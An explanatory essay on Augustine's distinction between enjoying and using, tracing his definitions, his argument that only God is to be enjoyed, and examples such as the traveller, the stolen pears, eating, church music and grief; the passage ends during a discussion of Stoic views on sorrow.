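# Augustine on enjoying and using: rightly ordered love, and what happens when a means is loved as an end

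## What did Augustine mean by enjoying and using?

The distinction between enjoying and using, in Latin *frui* and *uti*, separates two ways of wanting a thing. To enjoy something is to love it for its own sake and rest in it with delight. To use something is to treat it as a means to something else that one loves. Augustine of Hippo (354–430), a professor of rhetoric who became a Christian bishop in Roman North Africa, made this distinction a foundation of his ethics. He thought that all human vice consists in confusing the two, and that virtue consists in avoiding this confusion. Medieval theologians adopted the terms from him, and Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274) refined them.

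Like the Greek and Roman moralists, Augustine held that everyone wants to be happy and that people pursue everything else for the sake of happiness. Happiness here means a life that goes well as a whole. The ancient schools took it for granted that people want such a life and argued about what it consists in. Tornau (2019), in *Augustine of Hippo*, points out that Augustine treated the universal wish for happiness as an axiom and quoted Cicero's *Hortensius*, a dialogue now lost, in support of it. He also agreed with the philosophers that happiness comes from having the greatest good human beings can attain, and that it must be a good they cannot lose against their will. But he placed happiness in the life after death, and thought the philosophers arrogant for expecting to reach it in this one by their own efforts.

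### How people want a thing, and where its worth comes from

People want a final good for its own sake and an instrumental good because it leads to another good, as a patient wants bitter medicine for the sake of health. Augustine's verbs "enjoy" and "use" match these terms fairly closely, since people enjoy what they treat as a final good and use what they treat as an instrumental one. But enjoying also involves delight and rest, and a person can want something for its own sake for years without getting either.

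Knowing where a thing's goodness comes from doesn't settle whether people want it as an end or as a means. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers often treat these as one question. A thing is intrinsically good if it has its goodness in itself and extrinsically good if it gets its goodness from some other source. The habit of merging the two questions is old, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) still lists "in itself" and "for its own sake" together as customary phrases for the same kind of value.

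A memento can have extrinsic worth and still be valued for its own sake. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) observes that people value such objects because of a connection to someone they care about, and value that connection in its own right. A dead friend's watch has extrinsic worth because without the friend it would be an ordinary watch, but its owner may not want it as a means to anything else. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), state the general claim that some final values are not intrinsic, and credit it to Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill.

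Korsgaard thought that confusing the questions leads to serious errors. If anything with borrowed goodness is a mere means, then whatever is good because people find it pleasant is a mere means to pleasure, and a man who listens to a sonata is only using it to obtain a feeling. She thought that G. E. Moore and Immanuel Kant both avoided the confusion but disagreed about whether something can become a final good because people take an interest in it. Korsgaard sided with Kant, who held that rational choice can make a thing good.

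The point applies to Augustine because he held that all created goodness is derived. In *De diversis quaestionibus LXXXIII* (*Eighty-Three Different Questions*, a collection of short answers from the years after his return to Africa in 388), he argued that changeable things are good by sharing in an unchangeable good, which alone is good through itself. In Korsgaard's terms, the goodness of creatures is extrinsic, at least in its source. But it does not follow that creatures are only instrumental goods, any more than it follows for the watch. Augustine needed further premises to show that people ought to use the world and not enjoy it.

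### Three definitions

He defined his terms more than once over some twenty years, and the definitions do not quite agree.

The earliest comes in question 30 of the same collection, on whether God made everything for the benefit of human beings. Augustine starts from an older distinction between the honourable (*honestum*) and the useful (*utile*). Cicero had argued in *On Duties* that the two never truly conflict. Augustine agrees, and attributes the contrary opinion to ignorance. He says one could even defend the view that everything honourable is useful and everything useful is honourable. But in the more usual and proper sense, the honourable is what one should seek for its own sake, and the useful is what one should refer to something else. Enjoying and using differ in the same way. To refer a thing (*referre*) is to want it for the sake of a further end, and all of his definitions depend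 on this idea.

Augustine says that we enjoy a thing when we take pleasure from it, and use a thing when we refer it to whatever we are to take pleasure from. He then defines vice, or all human perversity, as wanting to use what we should enjoy and to enjoy what we should use. Virtue, which he calls an ordering (*ordinatio*), is the reverse.

So there are two ways to go wrong. A miser who delights in his coins for their own sake enjoys what he should use. The opposite mistake is to use what should be enjoyed. Tornau thinks that Augustine probably had in mind the "carnal" understanding of religion of which he often accused the Jews. A less polemical example comes from question 35, where Augustine mentions people who study numbers only to grow rich or to please others, and who possess a truth worth having without loving it.

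In Latin the definition depends on the gerundive, a verb form with the force of "ought". *Frui* and *uti* describe what a person does, while *fruenda* and *utenda* are the things a person ought to enjoy and ought to use. The definition of vice therefore presupposes a standard for sorting things into these classes, which Augustine begins to provide a few lines later. People should enjoy what is honourable, by which he means intelligible or spiritual beauty, the invisible beauty that makes visible things beautiful. They should use what is useful, and he traces all usefulness back to divine providence. He leaves open, at that point, whether they should enjoy every invisible beauty.

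Augustine then says it is not absurd to think that animals enjoy food and bodily pleasure, but that only a creature with reason can use anything. Using a thing requires knowing what to refer it to. Animals and fools lack this knowledge, so strictly speaking only the wise use things. Augustine draws the odd conclusion that someone who uses a thing badly does not use it at all, and that "abuse" is the better word. He reasons that a thing used badly does the user no good, that what does no good is not useful, and that people use only what is useful.

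This strict sense is hard to reconcile with the definition of vice, which includes using what should be enjoyed. If bad use does not count as use, nobody can do that. The Latin helps a little, since Augustine writes of *wanting* to use such things, and a person can want to do what he cannot do. It is simpler to suppose that he moved between a loose sense of the word, in which anyone who treats a thing as a means uses it, and a strict sense, in which the end must also be the right one.

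The remark about animals still holds despite this untidiness. Enjoying, in the sense of question 30, requires less than using does. A dog enjoys a bone simply by finding it pleasant, whereas a person who uses a thing has to hold two things in mind and see how one serves the other. If so, a creature that loses sight of its ends still enjoys whatever is in front of it. A defender of animals could reply that a squirrel buries nuts for the winter. Augustine would presumably have answered that the squirrel does not know that winter is the reason it digs, but his definitions cannot prove this claim about animal minds. Medieval writers kept returning to the passage. Duns Scotus cites it in his *Ordinatio*, written around 1300, when he asks whether animals enjoy.

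Augustine's idea of using also covers far more than handling tools. In question 30, perfected reason uses itself to understand God and so enjoy him. It uses its own body to do good, takes or refuses some things for the sake of health, puts up with others for the sake of patience, and studies others for evidence of some truth. It even uses what it abstains from, as practice in temperance. It uses other rational beings for fellowship, a phrase that has worried many readers. These cases have in common only that each thing is directed to a further end. A man who looks at the stars to learn something is using them, though he leaves them unchanged.

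The account of enjoying and using that later writers quote most is in Augustine's *On Christian Doctrine*, a handbook on interpreting the Bible whose first book dates from about 396 or 397. Augustine divides things into those that people should enjoy, those that they should use, and those that enjoy and use, namely people and angels. The things we should enjoy make us happy, and the things we should use support us on the way to happiness. To enjoy something is to cling to it with love for its own sake. To use something is to employ it to obtain what one loves, provided that one ought to love that thing. He illustrates the distinction with exiles who grow fond of the journey home.

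Augustine here defines enjoyment by love instead of pleasure, which makes the standard stricter. Later in the same book he grants that anything we love brings delight when it is near. Someone who feels that delight but passes beyond it and refers the thing to a further end is still using it. He enjoys it in the proper sense only if he clings to it and finds his complete happiness there. Pleasure alone therefore no longer distinguishes enjoying from using, and it is doubtful whether the dog with its bone would still count as enjoying it.

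Augustine also changed what he meant by "love". In question 35 he had said that to love is nothing other than to want a thing for its own sake, which would mean that nobody loves what he uses. In *On Christian Doctrine* he allows love for some useful things, including other people and one's own body, as long as the love does not stop at them. He needed the change because the Bible commands love of one's neighbour and he had just concluded that only God is to be enjoyed.

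Augustine's definition of using raised a puzzle, because referring one thing to another looks like thinking. In *Of Use, Which Is An Act Of The Will*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas considers the objection that use should be an act of reason and not of the will, because comparing and directing belong to reason.

In *On the Trinity*, a long work begun around 400, Augustine places use in the will, as part of an analysis that divides the mind into memory, understanding and will. When we judge whether a mind is good, he says, we ask what it wills before we ask how ardently. The will takes what memory and understanding contain and either refers it to something further or rests in it as an end. He defines using as taking something up into the power of the will, and enjoying as using with joy, where the joy must be "not any longer of hope, but of the actual thing".

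Enjoying is now a kind of using. Everyone who enjoys a thing also uses it, because he too takes it up into his will, but someone who seeks it for the sake of something else uses it without enjoying it. Enjoyment is also narrower than before, because it now requires possession. A man who longs for God for God's own sake already wants God as a final good, but on this definition he does not yet enjoy God, or not fully, because he has only the joy of hope.

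The wide sense of "use" is harmless in an analysis of the will, but it would undermine the definition of vice. If everyone who enjoys God also uses God, then using what one should enjoy cannot be a fault. The fault is using a thing *instead of* enjoying it, that is, referring it to some other end. The ethics therefore needs the narrow sense, though *On the Trinity* adds that wanting a thing for its own sake and having it are different stages.

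### Why only God is to be enjoyed

Augustine never set his argument out in one place, but the steps are all in the early works and fit together as follows.

1. Everyone wants to be happy, and if people ought to love a thing for its own sake, then a happy life consists in enjoying it.
2. Nobody is happy in a good that he may lose against his will, because he will be afraid of losing it.
3. Changeable things can always fail the person who loves them. An unchangeable good cannot, as long as he goes on loving it.
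4. Whatever one ought to refer to something else is lower in worth than that other thing, so nobody ought to refer the highest good to anything.
5. God is unchangeable and highest in worth, and nothing else is either.
6. Therefore people ought to enjoy God and not use him, and ought to use everything else and not enjoy it.

Augustine based his description of God on what he took to be common ground. In *On Christian Doctrine*, he says that even people who believe in many gods think of the chief god as something that nothing surpasses. They rank living things above lifeless ones, creatures that feel above plants, and minds above creatures that merely feel. They must then rank a wisdom that never changes above a mind that is sometimes foolish and sometimes wise. This ranking makes it plausible that an unchanging wisdom would be best, but it does little to show that one exists. Augustine thought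 the matter too obvious to need much argument.

Augustine's principle about worth shows only that nobody should treat God as a means. A person could accept it and still enjoy his garden as well as God. To rule out enjoying the garden, Augustine has to rely on his premises about happiness and loss, which are more open to dispute.

Augustine claims that a happy life consists in enjoying whatever one ought to love for its own sake. But the owner of the watch loves it for its own sake without expecting a happy life from it. Augustine can answer that this is not enjoyment as he means it, because the owner does not find his happiness complete in the watch. This answer works, but it limits what the argument rules out. People must not treat any creature as enough to make them happy, but they may still want many things for their own sake in a more modest way. Whether a good can be wanted both for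 itself and for something further depends on this difference between wanting a thing for its own sake and finding complete happiness in it.

One long-standing alternative to the premise about fear comes from the Stoics, who taught that virtue is enough for happiness. They could say that a good character already meets the condition, since nobody can take it away by force. Augustine took the concern seriously, and Tornau notes that his early work shares the Stoic interest in the independence of the wise. He replied that the human mind itself changes, and is in a better state when it fixes on the unchangeable than when it turns back to enjoy itself. He also did not think that freedom from fear is enough, since, as he remarks in question 34, a reckless man and a corpse both have it.

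Another critic might say that parents love mortal children, know they may lose them, and are still happy. Augustine has to reply that this happiness is incomplete. That is a defensible definition of happiness, but someone content with less can reject the premise without contradiction.

A reader may reject Augustine's conclusion because he does not believe in God, or because he thinks that friendship, knowledge or music deserve love for their own sake. He must then give up the claim that only one thing is a proper object of enjoyment and everything else is for use, but he can keep the definitions of enjoying and using. Whatever he counts as final goods, he can still love something else as though it were one of them, or treat one of them as a mere means. Augustine's account of vice describes both mistakes. He also still cannot refer a thing to an end that he has lost sight of. He needs his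 own standard of what deserves to be loved for itself, with reasons for it, because the definitions do not supply one. The argument from loss still gives him some reason not to stake his whole happiness on a thing that may vanish, although it no longer gives him grounds to think that anything safer exists.

### Where the distinction came from

Scholars have proposed several sources. Cicero is the obvious candidate for question 30, especially since question 31, the next item in the collection, is a long extract from his *On Invention*. There Cicero says that people should seek the virtues for their own sake alone, then lists things such as glory and friendship that attract people by both their worth and their rewards. This shows fairly clearly where Augustine found the honourable and the useful, but not where he found *frui* and *uti*.

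Others have pointed to the Stoics or to Varro, a Roman scholar of the first century BC. Varro's book on philosophy is lost and known mostly from Augustine's own report in *The City of God*, so it is hard to compare the two men's views independently. O'Donnell, in *Augustine's Classical Readings*, names Cicero and Varro as the main classical Latin authors for whom it is uncertain exactly which text Augustine read, but does not think the uncertainty crippling. Augustine himself credited the Platonists, in *The City of God*, with the view that God is the proper object of enjoyment.

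A conference paper, *The Philosophical and Scriptural Origins of Augustine's Uti-Frui Distinction* (2026), argues that it is a mistake to look for a special source, since the distinction was widespread in antiquity. According to the paper, three passages in the New Testament letters shaped Augustine's own version. Ephesians 5:29, on nobody hating his own flesh, helped him defend the goodness of natural things against the Manicheans, the dualist sect to which he had belonged for nine years. He took from 1 Corinthians 7:31 the idea that everything in this life is for use, and from 1 Timothy 1:5–8 the idea that the end of that use is love of God and of all things as related to God. The first book of *On Christian Doctrine* partly supports this account. Augustine quotes the line from Ephesians there more than once and says, in the wording of 1 Timothy, that the end of the commandment is love.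 It is clear enough that he read these verses in the light of the distinction, but harder to prove that they shaped it.

Scholars also disagree about how far, if at all, Augustine remained an ancient moralist. Chambers (2024), in *Introducing the Issues*, reports that Oliver O'Donovan and Nicholas Wolterstorff see a break between Augustine and the classical ethics of happiness. She argues that they have misread the Stoics and Platonists with whom they contrast him.

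## How does a means come to be enjoyed as an end?

Augustine defined vice as a confusion between enjoying and using, but this does not explain how people fall into it. They rarely decide to treat a means as an end. In *On Christian Doctrine*, Augustine compares them to travelers who, on their way home, come to enjoy the journey itself.

### The traveller

Suppose a man is living in a foreign country and cannot be happy there. He wants his misery to end, so he decides to go home, and he needs a carriage or a ship to get there. At first he wants things in the right order, since he wants home for its own sake and the carriage only for the sake of getting home. But the country he travels through is beautiful, and he likes the motion of the carriage. He begins to enjoy these things and no longer wants to arrive soon. Eventually the pleasure absorbs him, and he loses sight of the one place where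 he would have been truly happy.

The carriage still works and the road still leads home, but the man now wants different things. He need not have come to believe anything false, and if asked, he might still agree that home is better. At first he welcomed each mile because it brought him closer, but now each mile uses up some of what he enjoys, and arriving would be a loss. The man set out because he was wretched, a detail Augustine does not comment on. A pleasant journey relieves the wretchedness without bringing him home, so it takes away one of his reasons for travelling.

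Augustine allows people to take pleasure in a means as long as they still want to reach the end. Later in the same book, he recommends a passing fondness for whatever helps people towards God, like a traveller's fondness for the road or the carriage. In practice, it is hard to tell whether one is enjoying something in this way or as an end in itself, as Augustine found when he examined his own eating and his love of praise.

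Just before the story of the traveller, Augustine distinguishes three degrees of harm in enjoying what ought to be used: it slows people down, sometimes leads them off course, and may even make them turn back. A man who is only slowed still treats the journey as a way home. Once he is off course, he is heading somewhere else, perhaps without noticing, because he is still moving. If he turns back, he has given up the pursuit. The traveller in the story dawdles and then loses sight of home, but he does not turn back.

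Augustine's wording implies that the slowing always happens and the worse harms only sometimes. "Always" is a strong claim, since a traveller who enjoys the view may arrive in better spirits and no later. Augustine could reply that someone who rests in order to travel better is using the rest.

The image is misleading in one respect, because a real passenger who has lost interest in home will still get there if the ship sails on. In his *Confessions*, an account of his life addressed to God, Augustine says that the journey to God needs no ship or carriage. To travel it, and even to arrive, is to want wholeheartedly to go, so a man who no longer wants to arrive has stopped travelling.

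### How the change hardens

The man in the carriage could presumably rouse himself and tell the driver to hurry. Augustine thought this becomes harder with time, and he had his own case in mind. Shortly before his conversion in 386, he was a teacher of rhetoric in Milan, convinced that Christianity was true but unable to act on it. He had just heard about Victorinus, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric in Rome who had become a Christian and later given up his school. Augustine longed to do the same, but he writes that "the iron of my own will" held him back.

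Augustine describes a chain of four links. A perverse will gives rise to disordered desire, the desire becomes a habit when a person indulges it, and the habit becomes a necessity when he does not resist it. The person can therefore break the chain by refusing the desire or by resisting the habit while it is weak. Augustine does not say how much indulgence it takes to pass from one link to the next.

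Applying the chain to the traveller is an inference, because the passage does not mention using and the habit Augustine most wanted to break was sexual. But the inference is natural, since he describes his growing new will as a will to enjoy God and says that the world weighed on him like a pleasant burden.

Augustine's own state also differed from the traveller's, because he had not lost sight of home. He had long told himself that he was holding back because he was unsure of the truth, but by now he was sure. His ambition had faded, and his profession had become a chore. He compares himself to a man who knows that it is better to be awake and that it is time to get up, but keeps asking for one more minute. Habit can therefore hold someone to a lesser good even after he recognises that it is lesser, so reminding the traveller of home might not be enough to get him moving.

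Augustine found it bizarre that his hand moved as soon as his mind told it to, yet his mind resisted when it told itself to will something. It would not have given the order unless it already wanted the thing. He concluded that it wanted the thing only in part, because habit weighed the rest of it down. The Manicheans explained such conflicts by two natures in a person, one good and one evil, but Augustine insisted that both wills were his. He pointed out that nobody attributes four natures to a man torn between the circus, the theatre, a burglary and a love affair.

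He also held himself responsible for a condition he could no longer leave at will, because he had entered it willingly. This is plausible for habits a person knowingly forms as an adult, but less so for those picked up in childhood. Augustine also answers that the divided will is a punishment for a sin Adam committed with greater freedom. Readers who do not believe in inherited punishment will not accept this, and even those who do may ask why Adam, or anyone else, went wrong in the first place.

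### Why Augustine blames the turning

In book 12 of *The City of God*, Augustine argues that the fault lies in the will rather than in the attractive thing it loves. He is discussing the fallen angels, whom God had made with the same good nature as the angels who did not fall. When a will abandons what is above it and turns to something lower, he says, the turning itself is evil. Greed, for example, is a fault in the man who loves gold to the detriment of justice, not in the gold. In the same way, a man may love pleasure and neglect temperance, or love applause and disregard his conscience. Augustine says the same of power, which the proud love so much that they despise a more just authority above them.

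Taking away the greedy man's gold will therefore not cure him. Getting more will not help him either, since Augustine adds that someone who loves a good inordinately is wretched even if he obtains it, because he lacks a greater one. Some things may still be easier than others to love too much, and money is especially easy because it can buy so many other things.

In each of these examples, the lesser love displaces something the person owes, such as justice. Mann (2006), in *Pride and Preference*, argues that preferring a lesser good is not enough for sin. He imagines a man who admits that Mozart's music is better than John Philip Sousa's but devotes his life to Sousa's marches. Mann considers the man weak-willed but not sinful. He proposes that a sinful preference must also go against a command of God. A reader without religious beliefs could substitute another duty for God's command, but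 would still need more than a ranking of goods to explain why turning to the lesser good is wrong.

Augustine supports his view with a thought experiment. Two men, alike in body and character, see the same beautiful person. One desires an illicit pleasure and the other restrains himself. The beauty cannot explain the difference, because both men see it. Neither can their bodies or characters, which are alike, and if an evil spirit tempts them, it tempts both equally. Augustine concludes that the difference lies in their wills. But the example assumes that two people could be the same in every other respect and still choose differently. Anyone who thinks that choices follow from character and circumstances will deny this.

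What, then, made the one man's will bad? Augustine answers that nothing did, in the sense of an efficient cause, a cause that produces its effect by acting. He reasons by elimination:

1. A good will cannot have made the will bad, because then a good will would be the cause of sin.
2. If another bad will did it, the same question arises about that will, and so on back to the first.
3. The first bad will cannot have been bad from eternity. Badness damages the nature it is in, so there must have been something good there to damage.
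4. Something without a will cannot have done it either. If it were equal or superior to the will, it would have a good will of its own. If it were inferior, it would still be a good thing, and a good thing does not produce evil.

Augustine therefore says that a bad will has only a deficient cause. It is a falling short, and looking for what produced it is like trying to see darkness or hear silence. Eyes detect darkness only by failing to see. He says such a failure is possible because God made creatures out of nothing, so they can lose some of their being and goodness. But this is equally true of the man who restrained himself, so it cannot explain why only the other man fell.

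Critics have found this unsatisfying. Willows (2014), in *Augustine, the origin of evil, and the mystery of free will*, takes Augustine to mean that the first sin is inexplicable because it is an instance of evil. Willows explains that Augustine assumes we understand a thing by knowing its cause, so a will without a cause cannot be understood. Drawing on the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, Willows locates the mystery in free will rather than in evil. If Willows is right, the man who restrained himself should be as hard to explain as the man who did not, and Augustine's special account of evil explains less than Augustine thought.

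Seeman (2025), in *Lucifer's disordered love and the first-person perspective*, states the difficulty as a dilemma about Lucifer, the first angel to fall: either his fall was arbitrary, or God had made him flawed. Seeman replies that even an all-powerful God cannot make a creature that experiences God's goodness from the inside, as God does. Lucifer knew his own goods in the first person, as his, and God's only in the second person, as those of someone he faced. The two would have felt so different to him that he could have faced a real conflict of values and come to love his own goods more, although God had done nothing wrong in making him.

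Seeman's account fits Augustine's remark that the fallen angels were enamoured of their own power, as if they could be their own good. It also avoids calling Lucifer defective, since every creature must have the limitation. The traveller's case is loosely similar, because he sees the country through the window but has to think of home, though the contrast there is between near and far rather than self and other. However, the loyal angels had the same first-person view of their own goods. The account makes the fall intelligible by giving Lucifer a motive, but it remains somewhat arbitrary that he acted on it when they did not.

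Aquinas later disagreed with Augustine about the cause. He held that the will, which is good, causes its own first bad act. Before the act, it momentarily fails to make the intellect consider the rule that applies to the choice, and this lapse is not yet a fault. On this view, the traveller goes wrong when he chooses without thinking of where he is going. This account may be more useful to anyone who wants to avoid the mistake, because it identifies something they can do before choosing.

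### Using what one should enjoy

Augustine's definition of vice also covers the opposite error. In book 11 of *The City of God*, he describes people who want to enjoy money and use God. They worship God for the sake of money instead of spending money for God's sake.

His main example is Cain, who in the book of Genesis offers a sacrifice to God, sees God prefer his brother Abel's, and kills Abel. Augustine admits that Genesis does not make clear what was wrong with the offering, which was at least made to the right God. Relying on a New Testament letter that calls Cain's works evil, he concludes that Cain gave God something he owned but withheld himself. People like this hope that God will help them satisfy their desires in return for their gifts, when they should want God to heal those desires. Augustine thinks the same of whole societies that worship a god, or many gods, in order to win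 wars and rule others. He says that the good use the world in order to enjoy God, while the wicked want to use God in order to enjoy the world.

Enjoying what one should use is a more basic mistake than using what one should enjoy, because the second depends on the first. Using always requires a further end, so nobody can use God without loving something else more. If God alone is to be enjoyed, anyone who wants to use God must already want to enjoy something that he ought to use. A believer makes the second mistake when he uses his religion to get that thing. The first mistake can occur without the second. A miser who has never thought about God enjoys money without trying to use God for anything, and Augustine says that such unbelievers are in a still worse state than believers who try to use God.

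Using God to get something else can also be harder to notice. The traveller moves more slowly, whereas a man who worships for money may pray as often as a saint. Someone who prays for bread or health does not commit this error merely by asking. On Augustine's account, it depends on whether he wants these things in order to love God, or would abandon God if he could get them more easily elsewhere.

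### The stolen pears

These cases all involve something good that a person loves too much or in the wrong way. In the second book of the *Confessions*, Augustine tells a story from his youth that seems to involve no such good. He was in his sixteenth year, at home and idle while his father found the money to send him to Carthage to study. Late one night he and some friends shook the pears from a tree near his family's vineyard and carried off great loads of them. The pears were nothing special in looks or taste, and he had better ones of his own. The boys ate a few and threw the rest to the pigs. He says they enjoyed the theft all the more because it was not allowed.

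Augustine knew that the theft of the pears fitted his general view badly. People commit crimes, he says, to get some lower good or because they are afraid of losing one, and nobody believes in a murder without a motive. Even Catiline, a Roman conspirator notorious for pointless cruelty, killed to keep in practice so that he could seize power and wealth. His murders were a means, but the theft, as far as Augustine could see, was not. Augustine says that he loved his own *defectus*, his falling away, and not the thing for which he fell. *The City of God* uses the same idea to describe a bad will, but there the will falls away towards something good, whereas the young Augustine seems to have loved the falling itself.

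Augustine considers two explanations. He first suggests that vices imitate God. Pride imitates God's height, curiosity his knowledge and sloth his rest, and the young Augustine, in breaking a rule without being punished, was perhaps imitating omnipotence, like a prisoner playing at being free. He then says he would never have done it alone, and wonders whether he loved the company. He takes this back almost at once, since the company was "nothing", but then says that it produced his enjoyment of the crime.

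Most readers since Aquinas have thought that Augustine finds some apparent good in his theft of the pears, and so keeps to the principle that people always want things because they see something good in them. *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft* raises the difficulty that Augustine offers two such explanations. Scott MacDonald, whose reading Mann summarises in order to oppose it, favours pride as the explanation. On this reading, everyone who prefers a lesser good claims the right to decide for himself how goods rank. This claim is harder to see in an ordinary theft, where the loot has value, than in the pear theft, where the loot was worthless to the thief.

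Mann doubts that the young Augustine was claiming anything of the kind. He sees the boy as a scofflaw, who only wants to break the law, rather than a revolutionary, who wants to replace it, since the boy knew that theft was wrong and wanted it for that reason. Mann also points out that Augustine later denies, in *On Nature and Grace*, that all sins are sins of pride, since some people sin from ignorance or weakness. Mann himself thinks that Augustine sinned for the sake of sinning, and compares the theft to a millionaire burning a Monet he admires just to do something aesthetically dreadful. He thinks this is compatible with the goodness of everything God made, because the will and the pears can both be good even if the choice has nothing good about it. *The Theft of the Pears* (2016) explains that the conclusion still troubled Augustine because he thought his desire must have had a cause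 but could find no good sufficient to have prompted it.

The theft meets Augustine's definition of enjoyment, since the young Augustine wanted it for its own sake and delighted in it. But it differs from the traveller's case because it had never been a means to anything. If the boy was enjoying his own power or his friends, he was resting in a created good that he ought to have referred to God, and the definition of vice holds. If Mann is right, the definition fails here, because a theft is not something people ought to use.

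Some evidence suggests a more ordinary motive. A few pages earlier, Augustine admits that at this age he did shameful things partly for his friends' praise, and invented sins when he had none to boast of. He was writing about thirty years after the event and wanted to show how deep sin goes, which may have led him to dismiss the company as a motive too quickly. He never settles the matter. At the end of the book he calls his motive a tangled knot and says he hates to look at it.

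## How can a person tell whether he uses a thing or enjoys it?

Augustine could not say for certain why he had stolen the pears, and his adult motives puzzled him almost as much. Using and enjoying are hard to tell apart partly because the difference lies in what a person wants a thing for. As long as a means still leads to its end, someone who uses it and someone who enjoys it may do exactly the same things. Two passengers on the same road home may both take pleasure in the ride, but only the one who loves it for its own sake would be sorry to arrive.

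In the tenth book of the *Confessions*, Augustine, by then a bishop, examines himself as he was more than ten years after his conversion. He no longer went to the circus to watch a dog chase a hare, but if he rode past such a chase in the fields, it could distract him from serious thought, though he did not turn his horse to follow it. At home he would stop to watch a lizard catching flies and then praise the creator of such animals. He admits that he had not started watching in order to praise God. A person can therefore put a thing to good use and still be wrong about why he took it up.

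### Eating and church music

Augustine says that God taught him to take food as medicine. Hunger and thirst are pains and food relieves them, so he eats for the sake of his health. But passing from hunger to fullness is pleasant, and he cannot become full any other way. He compares the pleasure to a maid who attends on health but keeps trying to walk in front, and he may end up eating for pleasure while saying that he eats for his health.

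A person eating for health should stop sooner than one eating for pleasure. As Augustine puts it in Albert Outler's translation (online at CCEL), "What is sufficient for health is not enough for pleasure." If he knew how much food his health required, he could check whether he kept eating past that amount. But he often cannot tell whether his body still needs food or he simply wants more for pleasure. He also notices that he is glad not to know, because he can use the doubt as an excuse.

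That gladness is perhaps better evidence than the size of the meal. Someone who wanted only health would want to know how much food it takes, and would find the uncertainty annoying. Augustine does not draw this conclusion, and says he has not yet settled the matter. Still, the gladness suggests a sign a person can look for while the means is still working. If he enjoys the means, he may prefer not to find out where his need for it stops.

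Augustine can't tell from the kind of food whether he is using it or enjoying it. He points out that in the Bible Noah was allowed to eat every kind of edible meat, while Esau came to grief over a dish of lentils. Augustine also can't give up eating for good, as he gave up sex. He has to restrain his appetite without being too strict or too lax, and he doubts that many people manage this without ever eating a little more than they need.

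Singing in church raises a similar problem. Augustine finds that the words of the psalms stir people to warmer devotion when a trained voice sings them, so singing is an effective means to devotion. But the pleasure of the ear, which he admits for the sake of reason, can begin to lead his reason instead of following it. He says he sins in this way without knowing it and realizes it afterwards.

Augustine sometimes overcorrects and wishes the Church would get rid of its melodies. He has heard that Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop of Alexandria, made his readers chant the psalms with so little inflection that they seemed to be speaking. Then Augustine remembers how he wept at the hymns when he was newly converted, and he tentatively decides in favour of singing. If the singing moves him more than the words do, he considers that a sin and would rather not have heard the singer.

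This rule is hard to apply, because he hears the words and the tune together. He could listen to someone speak the same psalm and see how much of his devotion remained, but losing most of it would not show that he had been enjoying the tune for its own sake. He would expect the same loss if the tune had been helping him towards devotion, as it should, just as a lame man walks worse without his stick even if he does not love the stick for its own sake.

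### What people learn from loss

Augustine's best-known test is whether it hurts to lose a thing. He states it in *Of True Religion*, written about 390, in a passage Cohoe quotes in *What Does the Happy Life Require?* Augustine writes that we imagine we do not love changeable goods while we have them, and we discover what kind of people we are when they begin to leave us. He adds that we have a thing without loving it if we can let it go without grief. By "love" he seems to mean wanting a thing for its own sake, as he did in question 35.

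Augustine explains why losing a thing can hurt in *De libero arbitrio* (*On Free Choice*), a dialogue begun shortly after his conversion. Two men may use the same things, one badly and the other well. The man who uses them badly makes them like limbs of his soul, so losing them feels like an amputation. The man who uses them well is ready to own and manage them when he needs to, and even readier to do without them. These things include every good that people can lose against their will, such as health, freedom, family, reputation and money.

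Augustine had once suffered such a loss himself. The story takes up several chapters of CCEL's *Book Four*, from the same translation of the *Confessions*. As a young man, he taught rhetoric in his home town, Thagaste, where he had a close friend whom he had known since childhood and had drawn into the Manichean sect. The friend caught a fever and was baptized while unconscious. When he recovered, Augustine joked about the baptism and expected him to join in. The friend recoiled and told him to stop if he wanted the friendship to continue. A few days later, while Augustine was away, the fever returned and the friend died.

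Augustine came to hate every place where he and his friend had been together. He felt that he was living as half of himself, and he moved to Carthage, where his eyes were less used to looking for his friend. Looking back, he decides he had loved a man who had to die as if he would never die. A soul bound by friendship to people who must die is wretched, he says, and when their death tears it apart it "then realizes the misery which it had even before it lost them". On this view, his grief revealed a misery that had been there all along, even during the year when the friendship was sweetest to him.

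This is hard to believe of two young men who were happy in each other's company, unless one already accepts Augustine's premise about goods that can be lost.

Augustine learned very little from his grief for his friend while he was in it. He asked his soul why it was so sad, and it could not answer. Time and other friends consoled him, and he went on loving those friends in the same way. He explained the grief only some twenty years later, after he had changed his mind about what people should love. The strength of the grief was also a poor guide to what he loved. Tears had become the only thing he found sweet, and had taken his friend's place in his affections. He admits that he would have been even less willing to lose his own wretched life than he had been to lose his friend.

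Possessions seem a simpler case. In 410 the Goths sacked Rome, and many Christians lost their property. In the first book of *The City of God*, Augustine says that the weaker Christians learned from the pain of their loss how much they had sinned in loving what they owned. He contrasts them with Paulinus, bishop of Nola in southern Italy, who had already given away an enormous fortune. When the invaders took Paulinus prisoner, he prayed that gold and silver would not trouble him.

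Augustine grants that these weaker Christians had not preferred their goods to Christ. The pain of losing something can therefore show that a person was too attached to it without showing that he valued it above everything else. He would have to choose between two goods to learn which he values more. In the same chapter, Augustine gives the example of Christians whom the invaders tortured to make them hand over their money. He says that if any of them preferred the torture to giving up the money, they were not good men.

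The lame man's stick is a problem for this test too. A carpenter whose tools are stolen may despair because he can no longer feed his children, but another set would console him completely. A collector who loved those particular tools would still be unhappy. It may therefore be more useful to ask what would make up for a loss than how much it hurts, although Augustine does not put it this way. But this question works only for things people can replace. Nothing would have made up for the loss of Augustine's friend, and it would be odd to conclude from this alone that Augustine had loved him wrongly.

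### Does grief prove that a love was disordered?

The Stoics thought that grief always involves a mistake. Nussbaum explains in *Upheavals of Thought* that they regarded emotions as judgments of value. On this view, to grieve is to judge that one has lost something outside one's control that matters greatly to one's flourishing. The Stoics held that all such judgments are false because they thought virtue was enough for happiness.

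In book 14 of *The City of God*, Augustine reports that the Stoics allowed the wise man three calm counterparts to the ordinary emotions. He has will in place of desire, contentment in place of joy, and caution in place of fear. They allowed him no counterpart to sorrow, because sorrow responds to an evil that has already happened, and they believed that no evil can happen to a wise man. They accepted that sorrow might do a fool some good. Alcibiades, an Athenian politician who thought himself happy, wept when Socrates proved to him that his foolishness made him miserable.

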